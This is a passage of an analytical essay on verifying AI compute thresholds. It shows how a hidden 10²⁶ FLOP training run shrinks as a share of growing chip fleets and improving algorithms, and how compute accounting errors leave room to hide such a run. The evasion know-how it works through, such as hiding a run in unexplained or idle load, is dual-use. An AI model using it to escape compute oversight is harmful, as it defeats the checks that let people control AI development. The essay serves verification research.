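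The other large developers had somewhat smaller fleets at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the same run would have taken about 2% of the computing capacity that Google DeepMind used, 3% of what Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory each used, and 5% of what SpaceX's AI division used. Anthropic's fleet grew faster than OpenAI's in 2025. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents, and the run would have taken 15% of them.

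Even comparing a hidden run with a company's whole fleet may make the run look too small. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve its users and the other half for research and training. If its staff had disguised a forbidden run as ordinary research, the run would have been nearly 4% of the computing used for research and training.

### How long the share takes to halve

Suppose that a fleet grows by a factor of g every year while the threshold and the utilisation stay the same. After t years the run's share is its original share divided by gᵗ. It has halved when gᵗ equals 2, so that

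halving time in years = log 2 / log g

How fast the share falls depends only on the growth in computing capacity, so this formula omits the original share, the utilisation and the length of the run. Those quantities determine how large the share is today. The share of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP halves as quickly as that of a run at 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Yearly growth | An example of growth at this rate | Halving time | Time to fall to a tenth |
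|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Computing performance per dollar since 2023 | 20 months | 5.7 years |
| 2.25 times | Forecast of the world stock by AI 2027 | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| 2.5 times | World additions since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | World stock in 2025 | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025 | 6 months | 1.7 years |

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the world's stock would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 (the table's second row). If additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the industry will have sold more than that by then, perhaps 135 million.

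At recent growth rates, the share of capacity used by a fixed-size run halves about every six to ten months. If capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the share would fall about 10,000-fold over ten years. If it grew by a factor of 3, the share would fall about 60,000-fold. The share would be negligible in both cases, so the difference between these rates matters little for a treaty meant to last ten years. Whether growth can continue at anything like this rate matters more.

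### What could slow the growth

Additions to AI computing capacity have grown because of more spending and better chips. Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, the factor by which additions have grown each year. The data are too rough to support such a close match, because capital spending also covers buildings and things unrelated to AI, but the calculation shows roughly how much of the growth depends on money.

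Spending cannot grow by 70% a year for long. Epoch AI expected it to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product. In June 2026 Isabel Juniewicz calculated that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on reserves to continue. Two months later, Campbell Hutcheson concluded in a study of Anthropic that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two findings, both listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, are compatible, since investors could be willing to lend for another year or two but not to lend ten times as much.

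Growth also faces physical limits. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the supply of fast memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, held back chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. Electricity constrains the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if the trends of the time continued, the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. So far, more efficient chips have partly eased the electricity constraint. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

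OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a growing share of the total, which they can do only until they use most of it. Epoch AI illustrates this limit with two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, their capacity could grow no faster than the world's, and a fixed-size run's share of it would take longer to halve.

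A slowdown would make the share fall more slowly. Suppose that additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, and that spending then stops growing while chips keep improving by 49% a year. The stock would still grow about 1.9 times in 2027 and 1.7 times in 2028, and the share would take a little over a year to halve, instead of nine months. In a much sharper slowdown, the industry would sell only as much capacity each year as it did in 2026. The stock would then grow about 1.6 times in 2027, 1.4 times in 2028 and 1.3 times in 2029. The share would no longer fall exponentially, and each halving would take about twice as long as the one before. It would keep falling until owners retired old chips as fast as they installed new ones.

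A fixed-size run's share of computing capacity would rise again only if owners switched off more capacity than they added. The chips they already have can run for several years, so a crash in the AI industry would not restore the conditions of 2023.

### What a small share leaves open

The 0.2% figure is the run's share of the fleet, not the probability that someone would find the run. The share would be the same whether the verifier could read every chip's activity log or had never entered a data center. A verifier who picked one chip at random and could tell perfectly what it was doing would have a one in 500 chance of finding the run, but no one has proposed checking a treaty by inspecting a single chip.

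The run's share also depends on which group of chips it is measured against, and the verifier can partly choose that group. The run that uses 0.2% of the world's operating chips uses 2% of OpenAI's and perhaps 100% of those in its building. A verifier who checks one company or site at a time never has to find the run among 16 million chips at once. The world share is the relevant figure for a verifier who has no idea where to look and can only compare totals.

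The run's share of total capacity falls whether growth comes from more data centers or faster chips, but only faster chips make the run physically smaller. If operators only build more data centers, the run still uses the same 32,000 H100s and leaves as many traces as before. With GB200s, the operator could do the same computation in the same 90 days with about 13,000 chips and little more than half the electricity, which would make the run harder to detect by counting chips or watching power lines.

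The run is still large in either case. It takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $135 million at the roughly $1.95 per H100-hour that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024.

The share shows when a verifier with a given precision would stop being able to detect the run. A verifier who can account for all but 5% of the computing in any fleet would have noticed the missing 31% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 and the missing 8% at the end of 2024, but not the missing 2% at the end of 2025. With a margin of 1%, the verifier would still have noticed the run at the end of 2025, but would stop noticing it around June 2026 if OpenAI's capacity kept quadrupling each year. Each tenfold improvement in precision would keep the run detectable for about 20 more months at that rate of growth, or two and a half more years at the rate of the world's additions. A verifier who can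 overlook at most 10,000 chips, in a fleet of any size, would have found the run in all three years, even though its share fell 17-fold.

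## Compute thresholds that stay fixed, fall or follow the frontier

If the threshold does not move, a run at the threshold loses half its share of computing capacity every six to ten months. That condition is the third premise of the argument, and lawmakers can decide whether it holds by choosing among three kinds of threshold. A fixed threshold is a number of FLOP that stays the same until someone amends the rule. A falling threshold drops over time so that it keeps corresponding to roughly the same capability. A frontier-following threshold rises with the largest training runs, for example by covering every run at least a tenth as large as the biggest one so far.

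The choice among a fixed threshold, a falling one and one that follows the frontier determines how large a training run the verifier has to find and whether finding it still serves the rule's purpose.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶ are fixed numbers, but both laws provide for changing them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission amend its threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model poses a systemic risk.

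California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the text that the California Department of Technology published as *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The definition does not distinguish between number formats, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

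By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature whether to update the definition. The department can only recommend a new number, so the threshold stays fixed unless the Legislature changes it. The department's recommendations should keep the definition applicable to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and should favour definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the narrow scope but says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition up to date.

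California may come to rely less on its compute threshold. In November 2026, the Governor's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet, with independent testing during training and before release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closest to a falling threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its drafters chose low numbers because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The upper limit is below the training compute of some well-known open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).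 The parties could change both thresholds after the treaty took effect. They would have a reason to lower them, because the drafters expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable by then, "potentially much more".

A compute threshold defined by a number of chips and a length of time rises without amendment as chips get faster. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their study of verification to "large-scale" computing, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 3,200 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, while the same number of newer GB200-type chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵. But developers have also been putting more chips into each run, so a threshold of a few thousand chips keeps falling further behind the largest runs. To keep pace, a rule would have to refer to the size of those runs, which developers usually keep secret.

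### More capability from each FLOP

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program. By 2019, that number had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year.

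The estimates are higher for language models. Scher and Thiergart used a figure of about threefold a year from earlier research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They first needed a scale on which to compare models from different years. A benchmark, or standard test, is usually too hard for old models and too easy for new ones, so no single test covers a long period. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them to the equation

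score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a measure of how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models that share no benchmark can still be compared if enough other models link them.

The second step relates capability to F, the training compute in FLOP:

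C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit increase in log F with an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation includes four models of different sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, log F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Because the logarithm is natural, the FLOP needed for a given capability shrink by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

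This is a rough estimate. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in k becomes a large error in the result. The first two Llama generations imply reductions of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third value but had no strong reason to leave it out. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The central estimate rose to about ninefold when they looked at the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models. A rate of four or five is about as well supported as six, and a rate near 1 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

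The equation also assumes that better algorithms help runs of every size equally, which is probably false. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little in a small run and much more in a large one. His hypothetical example is a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If real techniques behave like this, the computing needed for a given capability falls quickly at first and more slowly once the required run has become small.

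Even so, a few years of progress at close to these rates would change which capabilities a threshold corresponds to. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant training compute. GPT-5 is about 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, so under a fixed cap the best permitted model would improve by about that much every two years. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 inspired the high thresholds in American bills. After three years of sixfold progress a year, matching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At fourfold progress a year, it would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are also well below the EU's threshold.

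### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier, which is direct evidence that this figure no longer marks it. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. The totals include reinforcement learning, so they are not low simply because Anthropic moved computing to a later stage that went uncounted.

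Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account supports the direction of Ho and colleagues' estimate but not the factor of six, because Anthropic did not publish how much computing each model used.

"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In a forum discussion the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Such figures are guesses based on hardware and prices, and the disclosure had just led Nesov to lower several of his. Others in the discussion asked what the disclosure means for Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms while monitoring every large cluster.

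Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

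A year earlier, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had raised the opposite concern, that faster computers and continued investment could push more models over 10²⁶ FLOP and so extend the law to more developers. Both predictions could be right. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $135 million at 2024 prices. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the same run costs about $60 million in 2026 and $27 million in 2028, so more companies can afford one. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover inefficient developers some way behind the frontier while missing efficient ones at the frontier.

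This complicates California's instruction to follow the frontier. A department that follows the largest training runs would raise the compute threshold over time, but one that follows the most capable models may have to lower it, as Anthropic recommends.

### An eighteenfold fall in a year

Suppose a rule is meant to prevent a certain capability, and a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach it today. If algorithms become six times more efficient over the next year, the developer will then need only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the world's computing capacity also triples that year, as the stock of AI chips roughly did in 2025, the share of that capacity the run needs will fall by a factor of 6 × 3 = 18. If both rates hold for a second year, the share will have fallen by a factor of 324.

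The following table compares the three kinds of threshold for a training run that lasts 90 days at 40% utilisation. It starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation at the end of 2025 and assumes that this fleet triples each year. Each cell gives the number of H100-equivalents the run needs and their share of the fleet.

| Threshold | At the start | After one year | After two years |
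|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 (0.2%) | 32,000 (0.07%) | 32,000 (0.02%) |
| Falling sixfold a year | 32,000 (0.2%) | 5,300 (0.01%) | 890 (0.0006%) |
| Rising threefold a year | 32,000 (0.2%) | 96,000 (0.2%) | 288,000 (0.2%) |

The share halves about every three months with the falling threshold, compared with every eight months with the fixed one. Better algorithms contribute more to the faster decline than fleet growth does.

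Both factors are uncertain, and their product is even more uncertain. If algorithms improve fourfold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share falls tenfold a year. If capacity triples each year, Ho and colleagues' full range for algorithmic progress implies an annual fall of between threefold and 150-fold. But even a tenfold annual fall would leave a verifier very little time.

A falling threshold, unlike a fixed one, can also let a run escape detection even if the fleet has not grown. A verifier who can overlook at most 10,000 chips will always find a run that needs 32,000. But if the required computing falls sixfold a year, the run will need fewer than 10,000 chips after about eight months, and this verifier could miss it.

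If the fleet quadruples every year, each tenfold improvement in accounting precision keeps a run of fixed capability detectable for about nine more months, compared with 20 months for a run of fixed size.

But someone who hides a run may not have the best algorithms. The sixfold estimate comes from developers at the frontier, and Anthropic believes that its methods are ahead of its competitors'. A government or company without access to those methods would need more compute to reach the same capability, at least until the methods leaked or were published. The factor of 18 therefore applies better to a leading developer that cheats than to a newcomer. A leading developer is also the most likely to have a large declared fleet in which to hide the run.

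### A run that grows with the fleet

If the threshold grows as fast as the fleet, a run at the threshold keeps taking the same share of the fleet. At the end of 2023, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken 31% of OpenAI's fleet. If that had been the threshold and it had quadrupled every year since, a run at the threshold would have taken 33% of the fleet at the end of 2024 and 29% at the end of 2025. With a fixed threshold, those shares would have been 8% and 2%.

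Real training runs grew at about this rate for some time. In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of the largest language models grew four- to fivefold a year, roughly in step with OpenAI's fleet, but the data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Before Anthropic's disclosure, *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, an analysis by Nesov, projected growth from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, also about fourfold a year. After the disclosure, Nesov cut his figure for Anthropic's next, larger model from 6 × 10²⁷ operations in the 8-bit format to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in the 16-bit format. The forecasts had assumed that developers would use more of their new hardware for larger runs than Anthropic apparently did.

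Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is about 3% of what Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 could supply in 90 days. Even a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0, would have taken about 9%. Companies can use the rest of a growing fleet to serve customers, run experiments and train other models. A frontier run's share of the fleet can therefore shrink as the fleet grows, and a threshold tied to actual runs could lag behind capacity. Tying the threshold to the capacity of the largest fleets would avoid this, but the rule would then cover no actual run if developers preferred smaller runs.

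Nor can frontier runs grow faster than the world's capacity for very long, any more than a single company's fleet can.

### Detectable runs and dangerous runs

A threshold that follows the frontier stays detectable because it stops covering the capabilities it once covered. The threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023 and quadruples each year reaches 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP two years later. Over the same period, sixfold annual progress lowers the computing needed to match the original run to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator could then match the capabilities of a run the rule was written to catch, using less than a five-hundredth of the computing the rule now permits.

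How well a threshold that follows the frontier protects people depends on the danger it addresses. If the concern is new abilities, the largest and most capable runs are the ones to watch, and older capabilities matter less once evaluators have studied them and defenders have adapted. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, and it gets cheaper to reproduce. A frontier-following rule would give the verifier a good detection record but offer little protection against such a model.

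A falling threshold continues to cover dangerous runs, but it also covers many more people. At 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.35 million and needs 320 H100s for 90 days. A run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval, costs about $13,500 and needs three or four H100s for the same period. Many university departments could pay for that. Inspectors would also have to distinguish violations from far more lawful runs near the threshold. The chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have done 500 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, or 50,000 runs of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on small-scale work.

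Lowering the threshold below the verifier's detection limit still has some use, because it gives the authorities grounds to act when they learn of a run in another way, for example from a whistleblower. But other parties to a treaty could no longer rely on technical monitoring for assurance that nobody was breaking it.

A treaty could also try to slow algorithmic progress. The draft treaty would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the restriction worked perfectly, the computing needed for a given capability would stop falling, and a fixed cap would keep corresponding to the same capability. The run's share of capacity would then fall threefold a year instead of eighteenfold. But an improved algorithm can be an idea in a few people's heads, which gives inspectors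 much less to examine than a building full of chips. Slowing progress would be harder still if AI systems did the research. Scher and Thiergart warn that automation could speed up algorithmic progress and greatly reduce computing requirements, and McCandlish expects that capabilities could advance faster even without much larger runs. California's proposed power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors would also affect the rate of progress.

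Some developers would rather limit a measured property of the model than the computing used to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Such a limit automatically adjusts for better algorithms, at least those that improve the first stage. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which provides much of its skill at science and programming.

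A limit on loss would also make a hidden run harder to find, because a verifier has to test a model to measure its loss. That is practical if the developer has declared the model, but to find an undeclared model, the verifier still has to look for the computing used to train it.

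## Total load, unexplained load and measurement error

The argument's fourth premise is that the amount of computing a verifier can miss grows with capacity. Whether it does depends more on what the verifier knows about the world's computing than on how much of it there is. A run can be hidden only in the unexplained load, the part that matches no checked use, so even a large load leaves no room for a hidden run if the verifier can explain all of it.

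### Two ways of watching the same campus

A campus with 100,000 H100s draws about 145 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would occupy 32,000 of these chips and draw about 46 megawatts. If the operator moves 32,000 busy chips from customers' work to the forbidden run, the site's total stays at about 145 megawatts. A verifier who can read only the meter where the power line enters the site could not tell the two uses apart from that total, even if the meter were accurate to the kilowatt.

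Suppose a second verifier has a record of every job on the campus and has checked the records. In 90 days the chips supply 216 million chip-hours. Checked jobs and confirmed idle time account for 213 million of them. The remaining 3 million are too few for the run, which needs 69 million, so it cannot have taken place there. If the campus grows tenfold and the unexplained load grows with it, to 30 million chip-hours, that is still too few for the run, even though the campus now supplies almost 2 billion more chip-hours. At a hundred times the campus's original size, the unexplained load would be 300 million chip-hours, enough for four such runs.

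*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) similarly divides the verifier's task into two checks. Auditors must confirm that the computing they can see matches the company's claims, and that no computing takes place outside their view. A reading of total power helps mainly with the second check, since a site that draws more power than its declared chips can use must be powering something else.

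Checking declared work is not enough by itself. A verifier could repeat some of a company's declared inference and find every answer correct while other chips trained a forbidden model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, therefore pairs such checks with measures to account for undeclared computation.

Even an honest fleet will leave some load unexplained, because chips fail, wait for repairs or stand by as spares, and no company records all of this perfectly. But if honest fleets of a certain kind always leave between 9% and 10% of their chip-hours unexplained, a fleet that leaves 13% will stand out. A company can therefore hide much less computing in a predictable gap in the records than in an unpredictable one of the same size, because the verifier knows more precisely how much an honest fleet would leave unexplained.

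### Compute accounting step by step

Baker and colleagues chose to account for AI chips because they are specialised and bulky, whereas electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up almost no space. Their method works like an ordinary audit. The verifier estimates how much computing the fleet did and subtracts an estimate of how much the declared uses required. If too little remains for a violation, the fleet passes.

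They describe three ways to make the comparison with sensors outside the chips. The simplest counts active chip-hours, for example with an electricity meter on the power supply of each server. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The declared operations come from the company's models, data and code. The verifier must separately confirm that the work was real, for instance by re-running a small part of it. The utilisation is the verifier's estimate of what a skilled operator could achieve on that kind of work.

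Suppose that a company has 200,000 H100s active for 90 days, or 432 million chip-hours, and declares 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, the declared work would take all 432 million chip-hours. But if the company actually reached 50%, the work took only 346 million. The other 86 million chip-hours could have supplied about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than one and a half runs of threshold size, and accounts that assumed 40% would show no gap.

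To close this gap, the verifier can assume 50% utilisation from the start. An honest company that reaches only 40% then appears to have 86 million unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues call the high assumption conservative because it errs on the side of suspicion. They suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than assuming a much higher figure, and helping honest operators reach it.

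The second method counts the operations the chips performed instead of the hours they were active. The verifier measures each chip's power, multiplies it by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and adds up the results over time. This total includes repeated operations, which the declared figure does not. During training it's often quicker for a chip to calculate an intermediate result again than to fetch it from memory. The verifier therefore has to allow for some repetition:

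operations accounted for = declared operations × (operations performed / unique operations)

Training requires six operations per parameter for each token, two of which process the token. A company that repeats those two performs eight. A verifier who allows for no repetition would then find a quarter of the company's computing unexplained, even if the company is honest. If the verifier instead allows eight operations for every six required, a company that repeats nothing can hide up to a quarter of its computing. A rule could cap the ratio of operations performed to operations required, but banning repetition altogether would make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally repeats nothing.

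In the third method, the verifier works out what pattern of power use or data traffic each declared job should produce, and counts only the chip-hours that match it. If a company found a faster way to do its declared work, its chip-hours might still add up but show the wrong pattern, so this method can help to correct the first. It would fail if someone could compress a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern, which Baker and colleagues list as a problem for further research. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work from power use alone would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. They think it would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples.

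### Where the remaining error comes from

All three methods are attempts to infer what a chip did from outside it, but chip utilisation varies widely. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill. The range is much narrower for large training runs, but a fleet also does many other kinds of work.

Power readings are also hard to interpret. The energy a chip needs for an operation depends on the number format, how much data it moves to and from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of its cluster varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. In a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 2% is 34,000 chips, slightly more than the number needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier can measure temperatures and correct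 for them, but the correction has to be accurate.

The error also depends on where the verifier measures power. A few standard meters can record the power of a whole data center, but the verifier must then estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each estimate adds some error.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses of AI could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error, which is another reason they limit their study to large-scale computing. They also point out that a violator could combine a small amount of computing hidden in declared data centers with a small amount on undeclared chips, so they suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall threshold. Accounts for the declared data centers would then have to be precise enough to reveal hidden computing equal to half the threshold.

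### Three ways for the error to grow

Let C be the amount of computation a fleet can do in a given period, T the threshold, and E the most computation the verifier can miss in that period, all in FLOP. Whether growth in C brings E up to T depends on how E changes with C.

The error is proportional to capacity if the verifier makes the same wrong assumption about every chip. If r is the error as a fraction of capacity, then

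E = r × C

and, as in the simplest version of the argument, a run of threshold size disappears into the error once C reaches T / r. An underestimate of the utilisation that a new chip can achieve has this effect, because a company that buys ten times as many of these chips gains ten times as much unexplained computing. More data of the same kind do not help, since every site repeats the mistake.

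The error grows with the square root of capacity if the fleet expands by adding sites of equal size and the errors at different sites are independent. Some sites then appear to use slightly too much and others slightly too little, and the errors partly cancel:

E = k × √C

The smallest hidden run that a verifier can detect depends on the number and size of the sites and on the measurement precision at each. Suppose that every site has 100,000 chips and that the typical error at each (one standard deviation) is 1,000 chips. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the typical error in the total for 16 sites is 4,000 chips rather than 16,000. If the verifier accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% and wants to catch 90% of violations, a hidden run has to be about 3.6 times the typical error, or 14,000 chips. A run on 32,000 chips is well above this limit. With 64 sites the limit rises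 to 29,000 chips, and the run is still just detectable. With 256 sites it rises to 58,000, and the verifier would probably miss the run.

This calculation uses only the company's total. If the whole run took place at one site, that site's accounts would be off by 32 times their typical error, however many other sites the company had. More sites would mean more false alarms to investigate but would barely make the run harder to detect. The square-root rule matters mainly for a run spread thinly over many sites.

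Total measurement error can grow in proportion to total load, rather than to its square root, for three reasons. Sites can grow in size instead of number, as the largest ones have. Sites may also share chips and software, so their errors are no longer independent. And an operator trying to hide something has a reason to make every error go in the same direction.

The error stays constant if the verifier can identify every job above a certain size and small jobs cannot be combined into a large one. A bigger fleet then adds records to check without making more room for a hidden run. Of the methods that Baker and colleagues compare, security features built into the chips come closest to this, because the chips could log their own activity. These features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. But today's chips are unlikely to be secure enough, and fixing a hardware flaw could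 mean replacing millions of them.

The table below starts from a fleet of 400,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and an error of 6% of the fleet. Each row shows how many chips' work the verifier could miss. The hidden run needs 32,000 chips for 90 days.

| Fleet | Proportional error | Square-root error | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
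| 1.6 million | 96,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| 6.4 million | 384,000 | 96,000 | 24,000 |

If the fleet quadruples every year, a proportional error hides the run after two and a half months and a square-root error hides it after five, but a constant error never does. Better measurement also delays this for longer when the error grows with the square root. Halving a proportional error lets the fleet grow by a further factor of two before the run is hidden, which adds six months at this rate of growth. Halving k lets it grow by a further factor of four, which adds a year.

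Baker and colleagues in effect accept the fourth premise for methods that rely on sensors outside the chips. They expect these methods to suit the early stages of an agreement, because the computing available will grow and the computing needed for a given capability will fall. The methods would remain useful for longer if society became more resilient, so that doing serious harm took more computing.

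### An audit with an error of 6%

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated the error they think auditors could reach. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and "capabilities R&D", which is research that makes models more capable. The proposal aims to slow AI development by capping the share that goes to capabilities R&D.

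Each company would log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type, user and other details. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, classify the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgment, and estimate how much capacity was idle. It might publish the results every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities R&D, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used.

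Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure.

The 6% is most naturally read as a share of a company's total computing. The published figures and the cap would also be percentages of that total. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes the cap as a limit on the percentage of compute used for capabilities R&D. However, Dean and Larsen's summary of their result does not state the base, and a narrower base would make the error much smaller. If the error were 6% of the computing for capabilities R&D, and that computing were 15% of the total, the error would be only 0.9% of the total.

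At 40% utilisation, a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents can perform about 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. An error of 6% is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over that year, or about thirteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, or about three runs. An error of 0.9% is about two runs in a year and half a run in 90 days. A verifier who examined 90 days at a time could therefore still find a single run of threshold size on the narrower reading, but could miss three on the more natural one.

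With r at 6%, T / r gives a capacity of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A fleet of about 540,000 H100-equivalents can supply that in 90 days. OpenAI's fleet passed this size in early 2025 if it grew steadily between its year-end figures. For accounts that cover a whole year, a fleet of about 130,000 H100-equivalents is enough, a size OpenAI passed in early 2024.

These calculations assume that the error stays at 6% as fleets grow. That figure is Dean and Larsen's estimate of what auditors could achieve, and nobody has yet tried to deceive a working version of the system. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy.

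The proposal's example disclosure lists 7% of the computing as idle. For 1.7 million H100-equivalents, that is about 120,000 chips, enough for nearly four 90-day runs. An auditor who accepted the company's estimate of its idle capacity would leave more room for a hidden run than the 6% error does. Spares, broken machines and racks not yet in use can legitimately be idle, but someone has to confirm that they are.

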